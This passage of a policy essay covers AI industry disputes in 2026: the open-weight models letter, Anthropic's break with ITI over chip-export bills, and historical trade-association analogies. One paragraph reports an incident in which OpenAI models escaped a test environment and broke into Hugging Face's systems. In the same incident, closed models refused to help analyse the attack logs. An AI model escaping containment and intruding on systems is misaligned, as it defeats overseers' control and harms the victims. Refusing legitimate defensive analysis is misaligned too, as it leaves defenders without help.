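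*奉劝Anthropic* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary that mocks Anthropic for holding out, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that he was glad to see the support and hoped America would win with both open and proprietary models. The commentary attributes the late signatures to the embarrassment of being the one company missing after everyone else has signed, since nobody minds being absent from an empty list.

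That theory is hardly needed for Google, because it already released open models. The Next Web asserts that OpenAI and Google did not sign on Friday for the same reason as Anthropic and then changed their minds, but it offers no evidence of what either company was thinking.

OpenAI's record before the letter is more mixed. A spokesperson told Axios on 22 July that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness". The next day its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing" (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Those remarks suggest that OpenAI needed little persuading on access. But it had also warned against distillation, which the letter defends, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* (Palazzolo and Efrati) reported that the two labs were privately warning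 officials about Chinese open-source models.

These positions are compatible, since the letter concedes that open weights carry risks and that some distillation is unlawful. Still, by signing, OpenAI publicly sided with companies whose main worry was a crackdown, while its lobbyists were reportedly giving officials reasons to consider one. Nobody outside the company and the administration can check whether OpenAI's private advice changed after it signed.

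### The case against Anthropic

By Monday 27 July, Anthropic was the only large American lab that had not signed. David Sacks wrote on X that the "entire tech industry (save for Anthropic)" supported open source AI, and that the rest of the industry should "watch these guys like a hawk". Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, said Anthropic was reluctant because open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, called the list of absentees "far more interesting" than the list of signatories, and tagged Claude in his post.

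Peter Steinberger, who works at OpenAI, said he was proud that his company had signed the letter while Anthropic kept quiet. OpenAI had not been on the list of signatories three days earlier.

Sacks's remarks carried more weight than the others because of his ties to the White House, though the sources disagree about his position. Axios calls him a White House AI adviser, The Next Web calls him a former one, and ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) calls him co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The difference matters because a company would have more to fear if a serving official, rather than an investor, told its industry to watch it.

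Critics accused Anthropic of using safety as a pretext to shield its closed models from competition. A good deal supports this accusation. Anthropic makes money by selling access to models that only it can run, and K3 came close to matching them at a fraction of the price while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios noted that margins at both Anthropic and OpenAI could suffer if open models make AI a commodity.

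Anthropic also had a more specific grievance than its rivals, since Fable was the model Moonshot had allegedly distilled. The Next Web observes that this made it the only company in the argument with "a direct commercial injury to point at". Sanctions against Moonshot could drive K3 out of the American market without a ban on all open-weight models. So Anthropic could honestly say it opposed a ban and still expect to profit from the measures it wanted.

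Sacks made a version of this argument on the *All-In* podcast. He said that American developers can download a Chinese model and run it on their own machines without sending anything back to China, and that companies such as Thinking Machines and Cursor had built on an earlier Kimi model. He argued that if the government labelled such models as tainted by unproven theft, it would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development.

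Critics also found Anthropic inconsistent. When the government restricted Fable in June, Anthropic objected that the order would achieve little because other models already offered the same capability. About 100 cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic, arguing that the order took the best models away from defenders. Companies that signed the July letter made much the same argument about open models. Axios reported that critics considered Anthropic an awkward messenger on distillation because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

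The June comparison is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model that it could monitor and withdraw, whereas nobody can recall published weights. The Next Web grants that this distinction is coherent but calls it "extremely convenient".

A larger problem for the commercial explanation is that OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, and both signed. Axios suggested that a company's business model helps predict its position on open weights, which fits Nvidia well but OpenAI and Google poorly. The distillation dispute might explain why Anthropic differed from them, but so might Amodei's beliefs, which he had set out in *The Adolescence of Technology* six months earlier, well before K3. The evidence shows that Anthropic stood to gain from some restrictions, but not that it refused to sign for that reason.

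The signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026). Every model that people run themselves creates demand for chips. Replit, a coding platform that signed, told Forlini it would welcome the price pressure from Chinese models. Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, joked that he was looking forward to Nvidia open-sourcing its GPU drivers and Microsoft open-sourcing Windows. He had a fair point, because the letter's main sponsors were asking for openness in a part of the market where other companies earned most of the money.

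The accusation was still circulating in August, when Fortune (2026) reported a claim that Amodei wanted regulation so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply. Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's chief brand and communications officer, called the claim "complete and utter nonsense".

### Amodei's reply

Amodei published his answer on Anthropic's website late on 27 July, after three days of criticism. He began by denying that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models.

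He described two fears. The greater one is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. He thinks this risk does not depend on whether models are open, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services. His lesser fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights increase these risks, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

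Much of the letter survives a comparison with his reply:

| Subject | The letter's signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Open weights let more organisations build on advanced AI | Agrees |
| Competition | Open weights create rivalry and lower costs | Agrees "at least for some use cases" |
| Customer control | Customers can keep their data and avoid lock-in | Agrees |
| Loss of control | Developers cannot recall weights after release | Agrees, and adds that guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply |
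| Prohibition | It is the wrong response | Agrees |
| Safeguards | Outsiders can find flaws and develop protections | Denies that openness necessarily makes this easier |
| Attack and defence | Defenders need models comparable to the attackers' | Denies that broad access necessarily helps defenders more |
| Distillation | Government should target unlawful uses, not the technique | Agrees, and wants a crackdown on industrial-scale operations |
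| Public investment | Government should fund shared tools and widen access to computing power | Does not discuss it |
| Testing | Protections should respond to demonstrated harms | Wants mandatory tests before release |
| Chip exports | Do not discuss them | Wants no sales to China of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment |

Two of Amodei's three proposals, chip controls and action against distillation, address his fear of authoritarian governments. He argues that China makes too few chips of its own for its models to overtake American ones, and that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American models but not level with them. His third proposal, compulsory testing, would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. He concedes that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological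 weapons because China has its own interest in preventing them.

### How far apart the texts are

Amodei used the word "necessarily" when he rejected the two safety claims, but the signatories had not. They wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security" and that defenders need capable models. They did not explicitly claim that defenders would gain more than attackers. To that extent, Amodei was rebutting a stronger position than the letter's.

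But the signatories' argument depends on something close to the stronger claim. They argue that government should not prohibit open weights because defenders need them. That conclusion would not follow if attackers gained much more than defenders from the same release. Amodei gives the example of biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

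An incident that July supports the signatories on cybersecurity. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used an open model, GLM-5.2, to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control, but weaker evidence about open weights in general, because a closed lab could solve the same problem by giving vetted defenders a version that doesn't refuse. The incident also doesn't show how much attackers gain from open models, and it isn't evidence about biological risks.

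The texts differ most over when government should act. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. A developer can withdraw a closed model once harm appears, but it can't recall open weights. Pre-release tests would therefore matter more for open models, but they would also restrict them more. If a test revealed a danger that monitoring could control, a closed lab could add the monitoring and release the model, whereas an open developer might have to keep its weights private. Amodei's rule could therefore favour closed models like his own, even though it treats both kinds alike.

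Anthropic could have signed the letter despite its disagreement. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that on 14 July Hassabis proposed a federally overseen body to test frontier models before release, with voluntary reviews that might later become binding. Google signed the letter less than two weeks later. If Anthropic had also signed, while publishing its reservations, it would probably have escaped most of the criticism. But it would have endorsed a safety argument that its chief executive thought was as likely to be wrong as right, and officials who later cited the letter would have had no reason to mention his doubts.

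Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter drew attention to their disagreement and away from how much of the letter it accepted. Forlini wrote that Amodei had "subtly undermined" the letter, and Willison wrote that Amodei had doubled down on his warnings. Bernheim's theory of conformity would predict roughly this.

### Absences that drew no blame

Sacks was wrong that Anthropic stood alone in the technology industry. Apple, Oracle and Salesforce do not appear among the signatories on Microsoft's page, even in the 3 August version. Thinking Machines, which Sacks had praised for building on Kimi, and Safe Superintelligence, the lab of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, are also absent. None of them drew nearly as much criticism as Anthropic did.

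These companies differ from Anthropic in ways that probably matter. Observers compare a lab with its closest rivals, and Anthropic's closest rivals had signed. Oracle and Salesforce do not compete to build the best model, so few readers would look for their names. Thinking Machines had joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that Nvidia launched on 27 July to promote open models, so there was little doubt that it supported them. Safe Superintelligence is a harder case because it is a lab with safety in its name, but it is secretive and was not central to the argument over Chinese models.

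Anthropic's past statements also led people to think they knew why it had not signed. Axios had called it the industry's "clearest public skeptic" of open weights at the frontier. Apple had not signed either, but its absence had too many possible explanations for observers to infer much from it.

Anthropic already had powerful critics before the letter, and some of those who attacked it over the letter might have attacked it over something else. On the day the letter appeared, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, claimed in a remark about a separate dispute that no AI company was "more hostile to the warfighter". 凤凰网科技's *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, traces the hostility partly to Anthropic's launch of products that compete with those of its own partners, and mentions customers moving to cheaper models. It also quotes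 a defender, Kevin Bryan of the University of Toronto, who said that worries about open-sourcing frontier AI were real and widely shared.

Benzinga mentioned Amazon's absence alongside Anthropic's in a headline, and Amazon signed within about a day. This is consistent with attention creating pressure, but Amazon also rents computing power to people who run open models and may have been planning to sign already.

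### The statement no large American lab signed

Nine months earlier, Anthropic's leaders had declined to sign another prominent letter, the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The Future of Life Institute checked the signatures against eight AI developers and found no corporate leader from any of them. The signatories included six current staff members of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, but nobody from Meta or xAI.

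Anyone who criticised Anthropic for not signing this letter had to criticise its four main American rivals as well. That made it harder to single out Anthropic, although a safety-focused lab might seem more exposed here than in July because this letter asked for caution. The chief executive of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, did sign, but this did little to isolate the American companies, perhaps because few people in Washington or Silicon Valley treat a Chinese company as the standard for an American one.

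The two letters differed in what they asked for as well as in how many labs signed, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of numbers. The Superintelligence Statement asked labs to stop pursuing what several of them describe as their goal, so hardly anyone can have expected their leaders to sign, while the July letter asked most signatories to give up nothing. Separating the two effects would require a letter that asked labs to give up a lot and that most large labs signed, or one that asked for little and that most ignored. But the Superintelligence Statement shows that a lab can stay off a famous list with few consequences when its rivals stay off it too. If Altman or Hassabis had signed in October 2025, Amodei would have had to explain why he had not.

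## Trade associations and the cost of leaving them

In June 2026, Mike Flynn testified to the Senate Banking Committee for the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association that Anthropic left three months later. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, Flynn (2026) said that ITI represented 80 companies, including chipmakers, cloud providers and "leading frontier AI labs". He criticised the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make companies track the AI chips they export. Anthropic supports the bill, but Flynn gave no indication of this. In a footnote, he cited Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing, as an example of the good work ITI's members were doing.

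### How an association arrives at a position

Most trade associations work in roughly the same way. Companies pay annual dues, usually scaled to their revenue, and the biggest payers often get seats on the board, which sets priorities. Committees of the members' lobbyists and lawyers handle particular subjects. USITO, which represents American technology firms in China, describes its members-only working groups as a way to "build consensus on advocacy roadmaps" (USITO, 2026).

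When a bill appears, the association's staff draft a response, normally after talking to the members who know the subject best. They send the draft to the relevant committee with a deadline, often only a few days away. Members send back edits, the staff reconcile them, and the president signs the letter on behalf of all members. Associations rarely ask all of them to vote on a letter, so a company that misses the deadline has in effect agreed.

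This process favours the members with most at stake. Suppose a bill would cost four of an association's 80 members $50 million each and be worth $4 million to each of the other 76. If reading the drafts, arguing over them and annoying important suppliers costs a company the equivalent of $5 million, only the four losers will take part. The association will then oppose a bill that would have left its members $104 million better off in total. This can happen even if the staff are unbiased, because they can only reconcile the comments they receive.

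Nvidia has a lot at stake in chip controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company earned $2.4 billion in China in a recent quarter from less advanced chips, even with its best products barred there. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia often chose to lobby through trade associations rather than in its own name. A letter from 80 companies looks less self-interested than one from the company that would lose the most.

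However, if several large members object loudly, the association's staff will usually weaken a letter or drop it, because they don't want to lose those members' dues. A strongly worded letter is therefore some evidence that few members fought it, but not that most wanted it.

An association can also count members who do nothing as supporters, whereas an open letter counts only the firms that sign. In the earlier example of ten firms, an open letter reached nine signatures through a cascade, but stalled at two when two of the firms disliked the text slightly more. Now suppose the ten firms belong to an association, and each would lose 8 by disowning the association's letter or resigning. Only the firm that would lose 12 by endorsing the text has reason to object. The association can therefore claim nine supporters from the first day without a cascade, even in the version where the open letter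 stalled.

Some companies are counted more than once because USITO represents other associations, including ITI, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the US Chamber of Commerce. A company that belongs to ITI is therefore also part of the constituency USITO claims. American associations that lobby generally have to tell members what share of their dues goes on lobbying, because that share isn't tax-deductible. But members can't tell from this figure how much they paid to fight any particular bill.

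### Three chip bills

Anthropic had been campaigning for tighter chip controls long before it left ITI. It argued in an earlier submission to the government, *Securing America's Compute Advantage*, that buyers in many countries could acquire about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $40 million, without a licence, and that smugglers could exploit this by making many purchases just below the limit. On 10 February 2026, Amodei met Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reported that she then announced plans for a bill with Republican Jim Banks to ban sales of certain AI chips to China.

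This campaign soon focused mainly on three bills, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all of them with bipartisan support. American Compass, a conservative think tank that backs the bills, reports the vote counts for two of them.

| Bill | House committee vote | What it would do, as reported in December | ITI's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | 42–2, January 2026 | Block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Eighteen months is "an eternity" |
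| Chip Security Act | 42–0, March 2026 | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced AI chips shipped abroad | Foreign buyers would suspect that Washington controls American technology |
| MATCH Act | Approved | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to align their own rules | It would hurt American dominance in world markets, as would the other two |

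In mid-July the sponsors got all three bills into the manager's amendment to the Senate's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report republished by Senator Jim Banks' office, called this a big win for China hawks. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to one has a much better chance of becoming law than it would alone.

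ITI wrote to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees on Thursday 3 September, asking them to remove the three bills. By the following Tuesday, Anthropic was leaving ITI. Curi reported that the reason was ITI's efforts to block the bills. An ITI spokesperson attributed the departure to the "broad consensus position of the ITI membership" that the bills should not advance in the NDAA, and added that "our membership is aligned".

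ITI could truthfully claim "broad consensus" even while Anthropic was a member, because the phrase allows for some dissent. "Aligned" is a stronger word, and it became more accurate once Anthropic, the known dissenter, had left. OpenAI and Google are also members, and neither publicly disowned the letter. They may have agreed with it, or they may have cared less about chip exports than about their relations with Nvidia and ITI.

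Anthropic did not leave at the first disagreement. It was still a member when Flynn testified against the Chip Security Act, nearly three months before the September letter. It had reasons to stay. In the same testimony, Flynn asked Congress to act against the distillation of American models by foreign adversaries and to increase funding for the federal centre that tests frontier models. He also supported a 90 percent budget increase for the bureau that enforces export controls, and Anthropic had asked for more enforcement funding too.

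ITI and Anthropic partly agreed even on chipmaking equipment. Flynn complained that companies in allied countries could sell China machines that American companies could not, and he wanted allies to adopt matching controls. The MATCH Act is meant to make them do so. ITI's members would presumably have preferred negotiation to a statute with a deadline. But a member that could have tolerated ITI's general principles had to accept or reject its position on three specific bills.

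### What became of the bills

ITI had reason to expect success. In September 2025 it had opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their most powerful chips to American customers before selling them to China. ITI (2025) called the bill "overly broad" and warned that it would strain the export bureau. SIA, the chip industry's association, argued that it would indefinitely pause legitimate sales that pay for research and new factories. Lawmakers left the Act out of the defence bill that December. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described this as a massive lobbying win for Nvidia.

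For a while, 2026 looked like a repeat. Mills reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026) that both chipmakers were asking the administration to strip or soften the provisions. The White House's view is unclear. Semafor reported that it opposed the bills, while Curi wrote that they had entered the Senate package after the White House gave technical assistance. Both reports may be right, since an administration can help draft a bill it opposes. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

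The defence bill was in trouble for unrelated reasons. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July to protest the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, the Senate's version still had only committee approval (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

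The chip provisions survived all this. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act so that foreign toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing a complete ban. As of 4 December, Congress had not voted on the final text.

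Anthropic's resignation from ITI probably contributed far less to this result than the scandal at Nvidia, the company with most to lose. The House committee had voted almost unanimously months earlier, and conservative groups such as Heritage Action were lobbying for the bills too. Scott gave his approval on the day his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chip smuggling and about his relationship with a former executive suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that House lawmakers had already questioned him for more than 11 hours that week. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott saying of the route by which chips reach China that "that door must be slammed shut".

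By then Nvidia also seemed to have changed its public position. Banks complained at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill the year before, "and now you're saying you're for it?" If Banks described Nvidia's new position correctly, ITI's letter against the bill still stood after Nvidia, the member with the strongest reason to want the letter, had stopped publicly opposing the bill.

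### Splits over state laws

Besides chips, Anthropic has disagreed with its peers about state laws on the safety of frontier models. This is the longest-running dispute, and Anthropic's position on these laws has been less consistent than its admirers or critics tend to suggest.

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. Anthropic did not support the original version. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop a proposed new state agency and to stop the state from suing over poor precautions before any catastrophe had occurred. Legislators adopted many of its requests. In August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he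 was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did associations including TechNet and Chamber of Progress. Anthropic was not the only frontier lab on its side, since Elon Musk, the head of xAI, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September.

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, and Newsom signed it three weeks later. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had opposed it, while OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state rules by complying with federal or European ones. The weaker duties probably mattered more to Newsom than Anthropic's endorsement, but the endorsement made it harder for the associations to argue that frontier labs could not operate under the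 law.

In between, Anthropic lobbied against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that Republicans had put into President Trump's 2025 budget bill. Trump officials feared that many state laws would slow the industry, and Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* reported 600 state AI bills in the previous year, 100 of which became law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. As with the chip bills, Anthropic was isolated among technology companies, but many members of Congress shared its position.

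The 2026 dispute in Massachusetts is over a proposal to require big AI developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks from their models every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic was at odds with other big technology companies over it. The assessments would be a heavier burden than SB 53's disclosure duties, and Anthropic would bear it as well as its rivals, so the proposal is a better test of Anthropic's sincerity than chip controls. The worry about regulatory capture still applies.

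Anthropic clearly paid dues to ITI while ITI was lobbying against legislation Anthropic backed, from at least June to September 2026. It is unclear whether Anthropic had already joined when ITI opposed the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. It is also hard to tell whether Anthropic belonged to any of the associations that fought SB 1047 and SB 53 at the time, because associations usually publish their current members without saying when each one joined. This obscurity is useful to companies, because a firm can endorse a bill under its own name while its dues help fund the campaign against it, and few people will notice unless the firm resigns.

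### Liggett and the tobacco front

Companies have long abandoned and rejoined joint industry positions, and the outcomes of some older cases are now known. On 4 January 1954, American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said they did not believe their products were injurious to health and promised to fund research through a new joint committee. Liggett & Myers, which made Chesterfield and L&M cigarettes, was the only major manufacturer that did not sign.

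Liggett stayed out of the tobacco industry's campaign in 1954 because, according to the public relations firm that organised it, the company preferred to ignore the whole controversy. Liggett was meanwhile promoting L&M's filters with the slogan "just what the doctor ordered". Its refusal to join was not a sign of candour or greater responsibility.

Liggett later joined the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying association, which the companies founded in 1958, and it joined the research body in the 1960s. Its membership did not make the group more honest, and Liggett came to behave like the others. In the 1970s its scientists developed a cigarette that caused fewer tumours in mice. James Mold, who helped lead the work, later testified that lawyers took control of the project and that Liggett never sold the product, partly because doing so would imply that its ordinary cigarettes were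 dangerous.

Liggett broke with the rest of the tobacco industry in 1996, when it settled lawsuits that its rivals were still fighting. In a March 1997 settlement with 22 states, it admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, agreed to put a warning about addiction on its packs, and promised to hand over internal documents, including records of joint meetings with its rivals' lawyers. The rivals went to court to stop Liggett from releasing the documents.

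Liggett's owner, Bennett LeBow, had commercial reasons for doing this. Liggett had only about 2 percent of the American market and could not afford to lose a large case, and LeBow had been trying to take control of the much bigger R.J. Reynolds. Liggett benefited from leaving. When the largest manufacturers settled with 46 states in 1998 for more than $200 billion over 25 years, Liggett owed nothing unless its market share rose above a set level. The same agreement closed the Tobacco Institute and the joint research council. In 2006 a federal judge found that the major manufacturers had conspired to deceive the public, but she imposed no remedies on Liggett because it had withdrawn from the conspiracy.

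Liggett abandoned its first dissent within a few years, when the industry was winning and rejoining had few drawbacks. A binding settlement held it to its second dissent, which would have been very hard to reverse once the documents were public.

### BP, Shell and Ford leave the climate coalition

Staff drafting and member review can filter what a trade association knows. The Global Climate Coalition, an American lobbying group founded in 1989, brought together oil, coal, car and power companies to oppose mandatory limits on greenhouse gases. In 1995, its scientific advisers wrote in a draft primer that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was well established and that the leading contrarian theories were unconvincing. The committee in charge had the passage on the contrarians removed, and the coalition kept telling the public that the science was too uncertain to justify action.

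BP left the Global Climate Coalition in 1996 or 1997, depending on the account. In May 1997 its chief executive, John Browne, said in a speech at Stanford that companies should act on climate change before the science was beyond doubt. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main association, responded that he had "left the church". Shell left the coalition in 1998 and Ford in December 1999, and DaimlerChrysler, Texaco and General Motors followed within about three months. This looks like a signing cascade in reverse, in which each departure made it more embarrassing to remain, although the companies were also all reading the same science.

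In 2000 the coalition stopped admitting individual companies and became a group of trade associations, so firms that had resigned could still be represented in it indirectly. It closed in 2002, saying that it had served its purpose. This was largely true, because in 2001 President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty the coalition had campaigned against. The resignations helped end the coalition but did not defeat its policy.

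Leaving seems to have harmed BP, Shell and Ford very little. BP gained a reputation as the thoughtful oil company and later adopted the slogan "beyond petroleum". But none of the three left every group that opposed climate policy. BP and Shell stayed in the American Petroleum Institute, which continued to oppose climate legislation. Ford belonged to the car industry association that sued California in 2004 over its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles, and it didn't join three rivals in a separate deal with the state until 2019.

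BP did not keep its position either. In 2020 it promised to cut its oil and gas production by 40 percent by 2030. It reduced that target to 25 percent in 2023, after energy prices had soared, and abandoned it in 2025, when it raised spending on oil and gas and cut more than $5 billion a year from its planned low-carbon investment. Shell weakened its own targets in 2024. These retreats came more than twenty years after the companies left the coalition, and industry pressure was not the obvious cause. BP appears to have given way to its investors, whose shares had lagged behind those of competitors that had promised less.

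### Apple, Exelon and PG&E leave the Chamber

In August 2009, a senior official of the US Chamber of Commerce called for a public hearing on the evidence for climate change. He likened the hearing to the Scopes trial of 1925, in which Tennessee tried a teacher for teaching evolution. The Chamber was also fighting a bill to cap carbon emissions, which the House had passed in June. PG&E, a California utility, announced on 22 September that it would leave the Chamber, and its chief executive accused the Chamber of distorting the reality of climate change. Exelon, which owned the country's largest fleet of nuclear power stations, followed on 28 September, and Apple resigned on 5 October.

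Exelon expected to make money from a price on carbon, because its nuclear plants emit none. The other two had less obvious interests, though PG&E also generated much of its power without coal. The Chamber's president, Thomas Donohue, replied to Apple that the company had forfeited the chance to help shape a better approach to climate policy.

There is little sign that leaving harmed any of the three. The departures embarrassed the Chamber more, because they led journalists to examine whom it represented. It had claimed three million members, but had to explain that only about 300,000 belonged to it directly and the rest belonged to affiliated local groups.

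The Chamber disowned the comparison with the Scopes trial but kept fighting the bill, which died in the Senate in 2010. It later sued to overturn the Obama administration's limits on carbon from power stations, and it did not endorse a "market-based" approach to cutting emissions until 2021. The firms that left were more consistent than BP. PG&E opposed a 2010 ballot measure that would have suspended California's climate law. Apple supported the power station limits in court while the Chamber was challenging them, and Exelon defended the government's authority over carbon before the Supreme Court in 2022. Exelon had a lasting financial interest in its position, which may be the simplest explanation for why it kept to it.

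### Arguing from inside

In 2009, Nike gave up its seat on the Chamber's board but remained a member, arguing that it could influence policy better by taking part in the conversation.

There is a serious case for staying in a trade association. A member sees drafts before legislators do, learns what its rivals are planning, and can remove the worst sentence from a letter that the association would have sent anyway. It can also still call on the association for help with other issues, which for Anthropic included ITI's support on distillation. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that if the members who care most about an organisation's quality leave first, it loses those who might have reformed it and can deteriorate unchecked.

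The older cases offer only modest support for the idea that members can moderate an association from inside. Liggett spent decades in the tobacco front and had less effect on it than it had on Liggett. The climate coalition's committee cut its own scientists' most awkward passage. The Chamber took more than a decade to endorse a policy resembling what Nike wanted, and by then public opinion and the views of many other members had also changed. However, successful moderation is usually invisible, because nobody publishes the letter an association decided not to send, so these cases probably understate what members achieve in private.

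The American Petroleum Institute is a better example. In 2019 and 2020, BP and Shell published reviews of their trade associations' climate policies and left some smaller ones that disagreed with them. TotalEnergies, a French oil company, quit the institute itself in January 2021. Two months later the institute endorsed a price on carbon. Members who stayed had presumably argued for this, but at a time when large companies were clearly willing to leave. Hirschman argued that complaints carry more weight when a member can plausibly threaten to go. Still, the institute conceded on the policy less likely to become law. Congress was not close to passing a carbon price in 2021, and later that year the institute opposed a fee on methane emissions that legislators were considering.

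Anthropic's nearest equivalent to Nike's choice would have been to stay in ITI and publicly disown the letter. This would have corrected the record, kept cooperation on distillation possible, and prevented ITI from claiming that its members agreed. But Anthropic's dues would have continued to support a campaign against bills it considered important to national security while Congress was deciding whether to keep them. Dissent within an association is also a slow way to change its position, which was a disadvantage given the defence bill's deadline.

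Anthropic also needed ITI less than a smaller company would have. Its chief executive could get a meeting with a senator, and other associations had defended the company against the Pentagon that March. A start-up with no lobbyists of its own would have lost its main access to Congress by resigning, so associations probably keep many small members that disagree with them just as strongly as Anthropic did.

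## Voluntary commitments and codes of practice

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised President Joe Biden that they would test new models for dangers before release, protect the models' weights from theft, and tell the public what the models could do. Because this joint position commits companies to more restraint, pressure to join it might make a careless lab safer.

Social pressure to join voluntary commitments works only if it leads companies to sign and signing changes what they do. Signatures have been fairly easy to get. There is less evidence about conduct, because outsiders cannot see most of a lab's precautions and hardly anyone measured them before the commitments began. Chemical, electricity and nuclear companies have run similar programmes for much longer, and researchers have been able to check some of the results.

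### The White House and Seoul

Companies signed the White House commitments in three waves. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

All 16 companies accepted essentially the same eight commitments. They agreed to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, secure unreleased weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also agreed to label AI-made audio and images, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, study the harm AI might do to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

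The first companies to sign the White House commitments agreed to them only for models more powerful than anything then available, so a company that trailed the leaders could have signed without taking on any obligation. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed the scope in September 2023 to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. But it created no way to monitor the promises and no penalty for breaking them.

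Sixteen companies, including firms from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining which risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the intolerable level.

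Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in the week or so before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline had an effect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories, so most signatories had kept the part of the promise that anyone could check online.

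Commitments that were harder to keep had a worse record. In August 2025, 60 British legislators accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March but published safety details only weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and no one was responsible for deciding who was right.

### The European code

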